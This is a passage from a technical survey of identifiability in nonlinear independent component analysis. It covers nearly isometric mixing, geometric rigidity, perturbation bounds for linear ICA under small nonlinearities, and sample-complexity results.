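Near any point, $f$ stretches space by factors $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ along $d$ perpendicular directions. These are the singular values of $Df$, and for a local isometry they all equal 1. If $\mathrm{SO}(d)$ denotes the set of rotation matrices, the distance from a matrix $A$ with positive determinant to the nearest rotation is

$$\operatorname{dist}(A, \mathrm{SO}(d)) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\sigma_i - 1)^2}.$$

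Buchholz and Schölkopf add up this distance, for the Jacobian and for its inverse, over the region $\Omega$ that the latents occupy:

$$\Theta_p(f, \Omega) = \left(\int_\Omega \operatorname{dist}(Df(s), \mathrm{SO}(d))^p + \operatorname{dist}(Df(s)^{-1}, \mathrm{SO}(d))^p \, ds\right)^{1/p}.$$

When observed variables outnumber latents, the same formula applies to the stretch factors within the curved surface on which the data lie. The exponent $p > 1$ sets how heavily large deviations count.

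Including the inverse helps detect functions that severely shrink some direction. A function that shrinks lengths in one direction to a thousandth of their original size loses nearly all information about that direction, but this adds less than 1 to the Jacobian's distance, compared with 999 to the inverse's. If every stretch factor is at least some $c > 0$, the inverse's distance is at most $1/c$ times the Jacobian's, so the inverse is unnecessary.

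$\Theta_p$ depends on the latents' units. A function that doubles every distance is harmless but scores badly, so one should measure the latents in the units that make $f$ closest to isometric.

The swirls that prevent nonlinear ICA from recovering the latent variables generally have a large $\Theta_p$. For example, a swirl that turns each point by $r$ radians, where $r$ is its distance from the origin, multiplies lengths at distance 1 by 1.62 in one direction and by 0.62 in another. A swirl that turns points by only $0.1r$ radians stretches lengths within distance 1 by at most about 5 per cent, and it turns points there by at most 5.7 degrees. In this example at least, a nearly isometric swirl changes the latent variables only slightly.

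### From local to global

A small $\Theta_p$ means that $f$ looks like a rotation near almost every point, but it doesn't directly imply that the rotation is the same everywhere. The rotation might change slightly from one point to the next, and these changes might add up.

The rotation can vary to some extent from point to point. For example, a swirl that turns points by $0.01 \ln r$ radians has stretch factors within about half a per cent of 1 everywhere except at the origin, but the angle grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero. Bounding the local deviation therefore cannot keep the rotation nearly constant at every point. However, as $r$ decreases from 1, the rotation does not change by 90 degrees until $r$ reaches about $e^{-157}$. The region where the rotation is badly wrong is so small that it hardly affects an average.

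A theorem from the mathematics of elastic materials shows that this is true in general. Friesecke, James and Müller (2002), in *A Theorem on Geometric Rigidity and the Derivation of Nonlinear Plate Theory*, wanted to derive the equations for bending thin plates from those for solid bodies. They proved that if the Jacobian of a map $u$ from a region of $d$-dimensional space into $d$-dimensional space is close to the set of rotations on average, then it is close to one fixed rotation on average. Their proof covers $p = 2$, and Conti and Schweizer later published the extension to other $p > 1$. Combined with a standard inequality that bounds a function by its derivatives (the Sobolev embedding), it gives, for $1 < p < d$,

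$$\min_{L} \lVert u - L \rVert_{L^q(\Omega)} \le C(\Omega, p) \left(\int_\Omega \operatorname{dist}(Du(s), \mathrm{SO}(d))^p \, ds\right)^{1/p}, \qquad q = \frac{pd}{d-p}.$$

Here $L$ ranges over rigid motions $L(s) = As + b$, and $\lVert v \rVert_{L^q(\Omega)}$ is $\left(\int_\Omega |v|^q\right)^{1/q}$. Because $q$ is larger than $p$, the left side gives more weight to large errors in small regions than the right side does. When $p = 2$, $q$ is 6 for three latents and 2.5 for ten.

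The proof builds on a short argument for the exact case. If $Du$ is a rotation everywhere, it equals its own matrix of cofactors. The cofactor matrix of any Jacobian has zero divergence, so every component of $u$ is harmonic, meaning that its Laplacian $\Delta$ (the sum of its second derivatives in each coordinate) is zero. Harmonic maps satisfy

$$\tfrac12 \Delta |Du|^2 = |D^2u|^2,$$

where $|Du|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For a rotation that sum is always $d$, so the left side vanishes, all second derivatives are zero, and $u$ is a rigid motion.

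In the approximate case, let $\varepsilon$ be the Jacobian's average deviation from the rotations. Friesecke and colleagues split $u$ into a harmonic part and a remainder whose derivatives are of order $\varepsilon$. The identity above then limits how much the Jacobian of the harmonic part can vary, but only to order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This keeps the Jacobian close enough to a single rotation that they can replace the curved set of rotations with its tangent plane. Korn's inequality, from linear elasticity, applies there and improves the bound to order $\varepsilon$. They do this on small cubes that cover the region, then combine the results.

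The improvement matters in practice because a bound of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ would allow a local deviation of 0.01 to become a global error of order 0.1. The linear rate is also the best possible. Reshetnyak had earlier shown that Jacobians which approach the set of rotations must converge to a single rotation, but his result, like the compactness argument for identifiable models, gave no rate. Latent recovery needs only bounds on $u$ itself, and Kohn had already found the optimal rate for those in 1982.

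### The theorem for nearly isometric mixing

Theorem 4.1 of Buchholz and Schölkopf applies this to latent variables. It assumes that the latents $S$ occupy a bounded, connected region $\Omega$ without sharp cusps, and that their density there lies between two positive constants. The data are $X = f(S)$. The selection rule is to take, among all pairs of a mixing function $g$ and a latent distribution that reproduce the distribution of $X$ exactly, one that minimises

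$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{dist}(Dg^{-1}(X), \mathrm{SO}(d))^p\bigr].$$

This is the model whose inverse is as isometric as possible on the data. (With more observed variables than latents, the distance is again taken within the data surface.) For $1 < p < d$ and $q = pd/(d-p)$, its latents satisfy

$$g^{-1}(f(s)) = As + b + h(s), \qquad \bigl(\mathbb{E}\,|h(S)|^q\bigr)^{1/q} \le C_1\,\Theta_p(f, \Omega),$$

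where $A$ is a rotation. The nonlinear remainder $h$ is zero for an exact local isometry, which gives back the exact theorem. Since only a rotation and a small error remain, any method that works for linear mixing can in principle take over from here, although one would have to check that it tolerates the error.

The proof applies the rigidity theorem to the map $T = g^{-1} \circ f$ from true to recovered latents. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of $T$ is the product of $Dg^{-1}$ and $Df$. If $M$ is the largest stretch factor of $f$, then

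$$\operatorname{dist}(DT, \mathrm{SO}(d)) \le M \operatorname{dist}(Dg^{-1}, \mathrm{SO}(d)) + \operatorname{dist}(Df, \mathrm{SO}(d)).$$

$\Theta_p(f,\Omega)$ controls the last term directly. The selection rule controls the term with $g$, because it ensures that the average deviation of $g^{-1}$ over the data is no larger than that of $f^{-1}$, which is the other part of $\Theta_p$. The bounds on the density let us convert between averages over the data and integrals over $\Omega$, up to a constant factor.

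Buchholz and Schölkopf state the product step without $M$, claiming that the distance of a product from the rotations is at most 1.5 times the sum of the two factors' distances. This is false for large stretches. Two matrices that each triple all lengths are both $2\sqrt{d}$ from the nearest rotation, so their product should be at most $6\sqrt{d}$ away, but it multiplies lengths by nine and is $8\sqrt{d}$ away. The proof works if the inequality above replaces theirs, but $C_1$ then also depends on $M$. The theorem is therefore safest to read as applying to mixing functions with a common limit on how much they stretch.

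When there are as many observed variables as latents, the selection rule is easy to apply. The raw data can serve as their own latents, with the identity as a perfectly isometric $g$, so the theorem implies only that $X$ is already close to a rotated copy of $S$. This case also shows that the linear rate can't be improved. If $f$ turns points by $\varepsilon r$ radians, both $\Theta_p$ and the recovery error are of order $\varepsilon$. The theorem is more useful for data such as images, where a few latents trace out a curved surface in a space with thousands of dimensions.

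### Where the guarantee stops

The support must be connected because a rigid motion on one part does not determine the motion on another. If the latents occupy two separate regions, $T$ could rotate one and leave the other fixed without stretching either. Photographs of cats and dogs with no intermediate animals might have this structure.

The density needs a positive lower bound for a similar reason. The selection rule averages over the data, so it hardly penalises distortion where data are rare. Requiring this bound excludes Gaussian latents, whose density falls towards zero. Buchholz and Schölkopf extend the result to latents with unbounded range, but they require $f$ to be exactly isometric outside some bounded region. The condition $p < d$, which means $p < 2$ for two latents, is less restrictive. On a bounded region, a small deviation for one value of $p$ implies a small deviation for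 every smaller value, so one can usually lower $p$ to meet the condition.

The constant is a bigger problem, because it depends on the shape of $\Omega$ and nobody has computed it for realistic cases. It can be large when $\Omega$ is a long thin strip. Suppose a strip 100 times as long as it is wide is bent into a half-circle within its own plane. The outer edge stretches and the inner edge shrinks by only about 1.6 per cent, but the two ends finish up pointing in opposite directions. By the formula that Friesecke and colleagues give for bent plates, the Jacobian's average deviation is 0.009 from the set of rotations and 1.2 from the best single rotation. The constant in their inequality for Jacobians is therefore at least 130 for this strip. Independent latents with bounded, connected support always fill a box, and the box is long and thin when one latent changes the data much more than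 another. In such cases $\Theta_p$ may have to be very small before the theorem guarantees anything.

There is also no practical algorithm for finding the most isometric model. Buchholz and Schölkopf don't prove that a minimum exists, but they show that coming within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible value adds an error of order $\epsilon^{1/p}$. They suggest that their theory justifies the success of Horan and colleagues with images that were only roughly isometric, but this justification is incomplete. The theorem covers the most isometric model, and nobody has shown that Hessian eigenmaps find that model, or one close to it, when the isometry is inexact.

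Finally, the theorem assumes that the distribution of $X$, including the surface on which the data lie, is known exactly. This matters beyond the usual gap between a sample and a distribution, because if the surface were known only to within some small error, the selection rule could prefer a spurious model to the truth. By a theorem of Nash, which Kuiper later strengthened, any smooth embedding that shortens all distances lies arbitrarily close to an exact local isometry, provided there is at least one spare dimension. The isometry makes up the missing length with very fine wrinkles. If a spurious model has swirled latents, they can be scaled up until its mixing function shortens every distance. A wrinkled version of this function is then exactly isometric and produces data arbitrarily close to the true data.

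So the density argument against polynomials and piecewise linear functions also applies to local isometries as soon as the data are uncertain. The theorem avoids it by requiring every candidate to reproduce the data surface exactly, which rules out wrinkles. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out the problem and suggest penalising higher derivatives, which are very large in a wrinkled function. Horan and colleagues cite the same theorem of Nash and Kuiper to support local isometry, arguing that any surface has a nearly isometric description. But if every surface has one, its existence is no evidence that the coordinates are the true factors. They acknowledge this and use their image experiments to test whether the coordinates match the true factors.

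### Are real mixing functions nearly isometric?

The main theoretical argument for near-isometry is that random functions into a high-dimensional space tend to have this property. Buchholz and Schölkopf consider $d$ latents and $D$ observed variables, each an independent random smooth function of the latents that varies equally in all directions on average. At any point, after suitable scaling, the entries of the Jacobian are independent standard Gaussians. Dividing the function by $\sqrt{D}$ gives a Jacobian $J$ with

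$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[J^\top J\bigr] = I, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|J^\top J - I\bigr|^2 = \frac{d^2 + d}{D}.$$

Each entry of $J^\top J$ is an average over $D$ independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it approaches its mean as $D$ grows. The expected value of $\Theta_2$ is therefore at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{D}$. For two latents and a 256 by 256 pixel colour image ($D = 196{,}608$), the formula gives a typical deviation of about 0.006.

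Real images won't come near that figure, because neighbouring pixels respond to the latents in much the same way. If the 196,608 values carried only as much independent variation as 100 random ones, the typical deviation would be about 0.24. The calculation also assumes that every latent has the same influence everywhere. Suppose the latents are the size and colour of an object against a plain background. A change of colour alters more pixels when the object is larger, so doubling the object's area increases the effect of colour on the image, measured as a distance, by about 41 per cent. Rescaling each latent separately can't remove this, because the stretch in the colour direction depends on the size.

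Random directions give better support to a weaker property, namely that different latents move the observation in nearly perpendicular directions. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, drew the columns of the Jacobian independently from a distribution with no preferred direction. They measured the departure from perpendicularity by

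$$c = \sum_{i=1}^d \log \lVert J_i \rVert - \tfrac12 \log \det\bigl(J^\top J\bigr),$$

where $J_i$ is the $i$-th column. This is zero exactly when the columns are perpendicular. For linear maps into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ much larger than $d$, they proved that

$$P(c > \delta) \le d^2 \exp\left(-\kappa (m-1)\,\frac{\delta^2}{d^2}\right)$$

for a constant $\kappa > 0$, and they extended the argument to nonlinear maps built from many linear pieces. But $c$ ignores the lengths of the columns. Polar coordinates have $c = 0$ everywhere, because the radius and the angle always move a point in perpendicular directions, yet a change of angle moves a distant point much further than a near one. They are not close to a local isometry.

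An approximate theorem for perpendicular columns of any length would therefore fit the random-direction argument better than one for near-isometries. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) now prove an exact theorem in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They show that perpendicular columns identify the latents up to order and elementwise transformation, even if the latents are dependent, as long as every combination of their values can occur. The theorem also requires the mixing function to be analytic, which data can hardly confirm, and restricts how the column directions of two candidate models vary relative to each other. They also trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine latents. Models with a penalty on the average of $c$ recovered the latents much better than unpenalised ones that fitted the data equally well, so favouring nearly perpendicular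 columns can help select a model in practice, at least when the true function's columns are exactly perpendicular.

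## Slightly nonlinear independent component analysis

Even the most isometric model leaves the latents rotated and slightly distorted. If they are independent, linear ICA could undo the rotation, but its theorem requires exactly linear mixing. Buchholz and Schölkopf therefore prove a second result, for data of the form

$$X = AS + \eta h(S),$$

where $A$ is an invertible matrix, $h$ is a nonlinear function and $\eta$ is a small number. The sources $S_i$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. We can assume that $h(S)$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every source, because we can subtract any constant from the data and move any linear trend into $A$.

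A standard linear ICA algorithm still has solutions near the directions that would extract the sources if $\eta$ were zero. These solutions recover the sources with an error of order $\eta$, and the MCC falls short of 1 by order $\eta^2$. *Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture* had earlier argued informally that mild nonlinearity should do limited harm, and Zhang and Chan had studied nearly linear mixing in 2008, mostly by experiment.

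### Contrast functions

Many ICA algorithms whiten the data, project them onto a direction $w$ (a vector of length 1), and score the projection by

$$H(w) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[G\bigl(w^\top \Sigma_X^{-1/2} X\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance matrix of the data and $G$ is a fixed even function, called the contrast function. Common choices are $G(y) = y^4/4$ and $G(y) = \log\cosh y$. A quadratic $G$ would be useless, since every projection of whitened data has the same variance.

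Suppose first that $\eta = 0$. Each projection is then a mixture of the sources with variance 1. Take a projection that is mostly $S_1$ but tilts slightly towards $S_2$:

$$y = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,S_1 + \varepsilon S_2.$$

Write $g$ for the derivative of $G$. Expanding $G(y)$ around $S_1$ and taking the expectation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,G(y) = \mathbb{E}\,G(S_1) - \tfrac12 \alpha_1 \varepsilon^2 + O(\varepsilon^3), \qquad \alpha_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[S_i\,g(S_i) - g'(S_i)\bigr].$$

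The term proportional to $\varepsilon$ vanishes because $S_2$ has mean zero and is independent of $S_1$. The direction that extracts $S_1$ is therefore a local maximum of $H$ if $\alpha_1 > 0$ and a local minimum if $\alpha_1 < 0$.

If $\alpha_1 = 0$, the expansion is inconclusive. A standard Gaussian variable $Z$ gives zero for every contrast function, because $\mathbb{E}[Zg(Z)] = \mathbb{E}[g'(Z)]$ by integration by parts. The condition $\alpha_i \neq 0$ thus means that $G$ distinguishes source $i$ from a Gaussian. For the quartic contrast $y^4/4$, $\alpha_i$ is the excess kurtosis $\mathbb{E}[S_i^4] - 3$, which equals $-1.2$ for a uniform source and $+3$ for a Laplace source.

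A source can be clearly non-Gaussian and still have $\alpha_i = 0$. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and $\pm\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each has variance 1 and fourth moment 3, like a standard Gaussian. The quartic contrast cannot distinguish it from a Gaussian, but $\log\cosh$ can, with $\alpha_i \approx -0.16$. The identifiability theorem for linear ICA requires only that at most one source be Gaussian, whereas Buchholz and Schölkopf need $\alpha_i \neq 0$ for every source to recover them all. They describe this as a general gap in ICA between what the data determine and what the usual algorithms can find.

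With two uniform sources and the quartic contrast, we can write down $H$ for every direction. If $\theta$ is the angle from the direction of $S_1$, then

$$H(\theta) = \tfrac14\bigl[3 - 1.2\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)\bigr].$$

The minima, with value 0.45, are at the two sources. There is also a maximum, with value 0.6, at 45 degrees, where the projection mixes the sources equally, so a local extremum is not necessarily a source.

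### How far the extrema move

A small nonlinearity hardly affects the whitening. Because $h(S)$ is uncorrelated with the sources, the covariance matrix changes only by a term of order $\eta^2$. The contrast itself changes at first order. Take $A = I$ for simplicity, and let $\varepsilon_j$ be the tilt from source $i$ towards source $j$. Up to higher-order terms and a constant,

$$H(\varepsilon) \approx \eta\, v\cdot\varepsilon - \tfrac12\alpha_i|\varepsilon|^2, \qquad v_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[h_i(S)\,g'(S_i)\,S_j\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[h_j(S)\,g(S_i)\bigr].$$

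This is the parabola from the linear case plus a small linear term, which moves its vertex from 0 to $\eta v/\alpha_i$. For a general $A$, the same formula holds with $A^{-1}h$ in place of $h$.

Buchholz and Schölkopf make this rigorous for contrast functions with three derivatives and at most polynomial growth, and for sources with enough finite moments (four for the quartic contrast, three for $\log\cosh$). Their results are as follows:

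- Theorem 5.5: If $\alpha_i \neq 0$ and $\eta$ is below some threshold $\eta_0$, then $H$ has a local extremum within $O(\eta)$ of the direction that would extract $S_i$ from purely linear data. Around that direction, $H$ is strictly convex or concave in a neighbourhood whose size does not shrink with $\eta$.
- Theorem 5.7: If $\alpha_i \neq 0$ for all $i$, there is such an extremum for every source. Collected as the rows of a matrix $W$, they differ by $O(\eta)$ from the correct unmixing matrix for the linear part.
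- Corollary 5.8: Gradient ascent (for $\alpha_i > 0$) or descent (for $\alpha_i < 0$) converges to the extremum if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps.
- Theorem 5.9: The recovered sources $\hat S = W\Sigma_X^{-1/2}X$ satisfy $\mathrm{MCC}(\hat S, S) \ge 1 - C_2\eta^2$.

The constants depend on $h$ only through its average size, so the same guarantee holds for every nonlinearity of a given average size. The proof locates the extremum to within $O(\eta^2)$ by comparing both the values and the second derivatives of $H$ with those of the parabola. Comparing the values alone would locate it only to within $O(\eta^{3/2})$.

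The sign of $\alpha_i$ also matters in practice. An algorithm that maximises the sum of the sources' contrasts will fail if $\alpha_i$ is positive for some sources and negative for others. *A convergence and asymptotic analysis of the generalized symmetric FastICA algorithm* (2014) shows that a method that extracts all sources at once needs to multiply each contrast by the appropriate sign.

### Why the MCC loses only $\eta^2$

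If an estimate of $S_1$ tilts towards $S_2$ by a small angle $\varphi$, its correlation with $S_1$ is $\cos\varphi \approx 1 - \varphi^2/2$. If the estimate instead contains an uncorrelated nonlinear remainder with standard deviation $r$, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2} \approx 1 - r^2/2$. Both $\varphi$ and $r$ are of order $\eta$, so the loss of correlation is of order $\eta^2$.

The faster rate applies only to the score, and the error in the sources themselves is still of order $\eta$. An estimate with the same variance as the true source and a correlation of 0.99 with it has a root-mean-square error of 14 per cent of the source's standard deviation. Halving that error would require a correlation of 0.9975.

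### A worked example

Take two independent sources, each uniform on $[-\sqrt3, \sqrt3]$, so that they have variance 1. Let the observations be

$$x_1 = s_1 + \eta\,(s_2^2 - 1), \qquad x_2 = s_2.$$

The term $s_2^2 - 1$ has mean zero and, by symmetry, is uncorrelated with $s_2$. Its variance is $\mathbb{E}[s_2^4] - 1 = 0.8$. The observations are therefore uncorrelated, with variances $1 + 0.8\eta^2$ and 1, so whitening only rescales $x_1$.

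Replacing $s_2$ by $-s_2$ changes the sign of $x_2$, leaves $x_1$ alone, and does not alter the distribution of the data. So $H$ takes the same value at $(w_1, w_2)$ and $(w_1, -w_2)$, and its slope must vanish on both coordinate axes. For the quartic contrast, a direct calculation shows that the axes are minima of $H$ for every $\eta$, and that there are no others. Linear ICA therefore returns $x_2$, which is exactly $s_2$, and a rescaled $x_1$, whose correlation with $s_1$ is $1/\sqrt{1+0.8\eta^2}$. This gives

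$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.8\eta^2}}\right) \approx 1 - 0.2\,\eta^2.$$

| $\eta$ | Correlation of $\hat s_1$ with $s_1$ | MCC | Root-mean-square error in $\hat s_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.873 | 0.71 |

At $\eta = 1$ the MCC is still fairly high, although the error in the first source is 71 per cent of its standard deviation. The MCC is an average over the sources, so the perfect recovery of $s_2$ offsets much of the error in the first.

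In this example, all of the error comes from the nonlinear term left in $x_1$, because the vector $v$ is zero and the extrema don't move. A cubic term moves them. Let $x_1 = s_1 + \eta(s_2^3 - 1.8s_2)$, where subtracting $1.8s_2$ removes the linear trend, and keep $x_2 = s_2$. With the quartic contrast, the direction for $s_2$ has $v = 0.62$ and $\alpha = -1.2$, so it turns by about $0.51\eta$ radians, or 3 degrees at $\eta = 0.1$. The direction for $s_1$ doesn't change to first order, so the two extrema are no longer perpendicular. An algorithm that forces its directions to be perpendicular while optimising the sum of the two contrasts instead turns both by about $0.26\eta$. With or without this constraint, the error in the directions is of order $\eta$ and reduces the MCC by an amount of order $\eta^2$.

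### Combining the theorem with near-isometry

Theorem 5.11 joins this result to the one for nearly isometric mixing. It keeps the earlier conditions on the latents' support and density, and adds that the latents are independent with $\alpha_i \neq 0$ for each of them. The argument has three steps:

1. Choose the most isometric model of the data. Its latents are a rotated and shifted copy of $S$ plus a remainder of order $\Theta_p$, the mixing function's departure from isometry.
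2. Regress the remainder on the sources and move its linear part into the matrix, which stays invertible if $\Theta_p$ is small. What is left is uncorrelated with the sources.
3. The latents now follow the slightly nonlinear model with $\eta$ proportional to $\Theta_p$, so linear ICA applies.

For sufficiently small $\Theta_p$, the result is

$$\mathrm{MCC}(\hat S, S) \ge 1 - C_3\,\Theta_p^2(f, \Omega).$$

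If the contrast function requires $q$ moments, the $p$ to use is $dq/(d+q)$, which is $4/3$ for two latents and the quartic contrast.

We can check the scaling on the quadratic example. At each point, the mixing function stretches one direction by a factor $\sigma$ and shrinks another by the same factor, where $\sigma - 1/\sigma = 2\eta|s_2|$. For small $\eta$, the Jacobian's distance from the nearest rotation is therefore about $\sqrt2\,\eta|s_2|$, and the same holds for its inverse. Adding this up over the square gives $\Theta_{4/3} \approx 14\eta$. Because the example has as many observed variables as latents, step 1 can use the raw data, and the whole procedure is linear ICA. Its MCC is about $1 - 0.2\eta^2$, or $1 - 0.001\,\Theta_{4/3}^2$, which agrees with the theorem's rate. The theorem does not give the factor 0.001, because $C_3$ depends on the unknown constant from the rigidity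 step.

### Simulations

Buchholz and Schölkopf tested the predicted rates on artificial data with five independent Laplace sources and a random matrix $A$. The nonlinear term was cubic in each source, with its mean and linear trend removed, and had variance 1. They ran FastICA, a popular algorithm that approximates Newton's method, on a million samples for values of $\eta$ between 0.001 and 1, and repeated this five times.

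The errors in the directions and in the MCC roughly followed the predicted powers of $\eta$ for $\eta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Below 0.01, sampling error of about 0.001 masked the second-order error in the directions. Above 0.1, the directions were already so far off that increasing $\eta$ further made little difference. The useful range was much narrower than in the example with uniform sources. One likely reason is the heavy tails of the Laplace sources, whose cubes are occasionally very large. Another is the random matrix $A$, because the effective nonlinearity is $A^{-1}h$, which can be much larger than $h$.

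In the simulations, the algorithm was started at the correct directions, which no real user would know, to keep it away from spurious extrema. The results therefore support the predicted location of the nearby extremum, but provide no evidence that an algorithm starting elsewhere would find it.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorems establish that good solutions exist and attract nearby starting points, but they don't exclude other extrema, which are a problem even when the mixing is exactly linear. *A study of the fixed points and spurious solutions* (Wei, 2014) proves that FastICA has a spurious fixed point between any two sources whose $\alpha_i$ have the same sign. If the two sources have the same distribution, this point lies at 45 degrees to each, so the estimate mixes them equally.

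Most of these points repel the algorithm, but a loose stopping rule can halt it there. Wei estimates that making such false stops ten times rarer requires a tolerance a hundred times smaller. Other spurious points attract the algorithm. With certain lopsided two-peaked sources, Wei found that FastICA with $\log\cosh$ systematically converged to wrong answers, even under a stricter stopping rule. With the quartic contrast, only the true directions attract FastICA. Buchholz and Schölkopf expect a similar guarantee for the quartic contrast to hold under a small nonlinearity, but they have not proved it.

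The guarantee also weakens as any $\alpha_i$ approaches zero. The first-order shift is $\eta v/\alpha_i$, and the bound on the second-order error in their proof grows like $1/|\alpha_i|^3$. If the source in the cubic example had $\alpha_i = 0.05$ instead of $-1.2$ but the same $v$, a nonlinearity of $\eta = 0.01$ would turn its direction by 7 degrees. This problem may be avoidable for bounded sources, because the shape of the box they fill is enough to identify them when the mixing is exactly linear. Extending that argument to nearly linear mixing would remove the need for a contrast function, but Buchholz and Schölkopf consider it difficult to do so with explicit error bounds.

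The theorems do not cover additive noise, finite samples or dependent sources. They also do not cover the convergence of FastICA, since the corollary applies only to gradient methods. *Nonparametric Evaluation of Noisy ICA Solutions* (2024) proves that a related iterative method converges from a good starting point when the data are noisy, but it assumes exactly linear mixing.

### Related results and a 2026 extension

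The results so far require the nonlinear part to be small from the start. *On the achievability of blind source separation for high-dimensional nonlinear source mixtures* (Isomura, 2018) gives conditions under which ordinary linear methods can make it small. If the observations have high enough dimension, the leading principal components of the data (the directions of greatest variance) are approximately a linear transformation of the sources, which linear ICA can then separate. This could explain why linear ICA sometimes works on data whose mixing is nonlinear and not close to isometric.

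Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, come closest to extending the theorem of Buchholz and Schölkopf. They start with a finite set of whitened data points in $D$ dimensions, each of length at most $a$, and move every point by at most $b$ while keeping the data white. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ bound the first and second derivatives of the contrast function. Suppose also that the ICA objective has curvature at least $\mu$ at its optimum, and keeps it under any perturbation of this size. The perturbed problem then has a solution whose components differ from the original ones, at every data point, by at most

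$$b + \frac{L_2(a+b) + \sqrt{D}\,L_1}{\mu}\,ab.$$

For small $b$ the rate is again linear. The perturbation need not be a function of the sources, the sources need not be independent, and the bound holds for any sample size. The main drawback is the assumption about $\mu$, which plays the role of $|\alpha_i|$. Buchholz and Schölkopf derive the curvature from the distribution of the sources when $\eta$ is small, whereas Nelson and colleagues assume it. The bound can also be very loose. In the quadratic example with the quartic contrast, it is on the order of a hundred times the actual error.

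This lemma compares the results of ICA on two versions of the data, neither of which has to contain the true sources. Another theorem by Nelson and colleagues concerns recovery of the true sources. It assumes that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the mixing function stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+\delta$. A model that reconstructs the data perfectly, with a decoder under a similar restriction, then recovers the sources after whitening and ICA, up to order, sign and a bounded error. The error bound holds at essentially every point, while Theorem 5.11 bounds only an average. However, the distortion must be small everywhere, and the bound from the distance-preservation step grows like the square root of the distortion instead of in proportion to it. A distortion of 1 per cent can thus become an error of order 10 per cent, times a constant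 that depends on the number of latents.

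## Finite samples and imperfectly fitted functions

The bounds for nearly isometric and slightly nonlinear mixing assume the learner knows the data distribution exactly. A real learner has $n$ samples and a network of limited size, and both add error even when the model is correct. Statisticians understand the size of this error well for linear ICA. For nonlinear ICA, the first proven bound shrinks very slowly as $n$ grows, and a 2026 paper that claims a much faster rate has serious gaps in its proofs.

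### Sampling error in linear ICA

Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, ask how accurately any method can estimate $d$ unmixing directions from whitened data. They assume that every source has excess kurtosis bounded away from zero and finite moments of order slightly above eight. The smallest achievable worst-case error, measured as the sine of the angle between true and estimated directions, is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Because $1 - \mathrm{MCC}$ scales with the square of the angle, it falls faster, like $d/n$.

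Sources close to Gaussian need many more samples because their kurtosis carries the signal. Take two sources with the same distribution and a small excess kurtosis $\kappa$, and choose the rotation that optimises the sum of their quartic contrasts. The curvature of this objective is proportional to $\kappa$, but sampling noise tilts it by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$ that does not shrink with $\kappa$. The typical error in the angle is therefore about

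$$\frac{\sqrt3}{|\kappa|\sqrt n} \text{ radians.}$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, reducing the error to one degree takes about a million samples. For two uniform sources, where $\kappa = -1.2$, a similar calculation gives about 700. A better contrast function would hardly help if the sources differ from a Gaussian mainly in their kurtosis, because the Fisher information, which limits the precision of any unbiased estimator, is then only about $\kappa^2/3$ per sample.

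In high dimensions, computation becomes an obstacle too. Many algorithms, including the usual form of FastICA, search for directions with extreme sample kurtosis. A whitened data point has length about $\sqrt d$, so its projection onto the direction pointing straight at it is also about $\sqrt d$. That one point adds about $d^2/n$ to the sample fourth moment in that direction, which far exceeds the real signal if $n$ is much smaller than $d^2$. Auddy and Yuan prove that the direction of greatest sample kurtosis is then nearly perpendicular to every true direction.

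Their method that achieves $\sqrt{d/n}$ at every sample size is too slow to run except in low dimensions. They also give a practical version of FastICA, with a better starting point, that reaches the same rate once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$. No algorithm that computes low-degree polynomials of the data can succeed with fewer samples, up to a logarithmic factor. *Max vs Min* (Vempala, 2014) had already presented a polynomial-time algorithm that needs a number of samples nearly linear in $d$. If both results hold for the same sources, that algorithm must fall outside the low-degree class.

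### How an auxiliary variable restores identifiability

Nonlinear ICA needs more information than independence, whatever the sample size. One source of it is an auxiliary variable $u$, observed alongside $x$, that changes the distributions of the sources. For a recording, $u$ could be the time segment from which each sample comes. The sources must be independent given $u$, so that

$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^d q_i(s_i, u).$$

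Suppose two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the first segment, but have variances 1 and 4 in the second. A swirl leaves the first segment's distribution unchanged but makes the sources dependent in the second, so data from the second segment can rule it out.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner turned this idea into a general method in 2019, called generalised contrastive learning. It trains a classifier to distinguish true pairs $(x, u)$ from shuffled pairs, in which $u$ comes from a randomly chosen other sample. The classifier gives a pair the probability $1/(1 + e^{-r})$ of being true, where

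$$r(x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i\bigl(h_i(x), u\bigr).$$

Neural networks represent the functions $h_i$ and $\phi_i$. After training, one discards the $\phi_i$ and keeps $y = h(x)$ as the estimated sources.

To see why this works, suppose there are unlimited data and the networks can represent any function. The best classifier then has

$$r^*(x, u) = \log\frac{p(x, u)}{p(x)\,p(u)} = \log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x).$$

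Both densities on the right pick up the same Jacobian factor when we rewrite them in terms of the sources, so the factor cancels. Let $v$ be the map from the estimated to the true sources, $s = v(y)$. Then for every $y$ and $u$,

$$\sum_i \phi_i(y_i, u) = \sum_i q_i\bigl(v_i(y), u\bigr) - \log p_s\bigl(v(y)\bigr).$$

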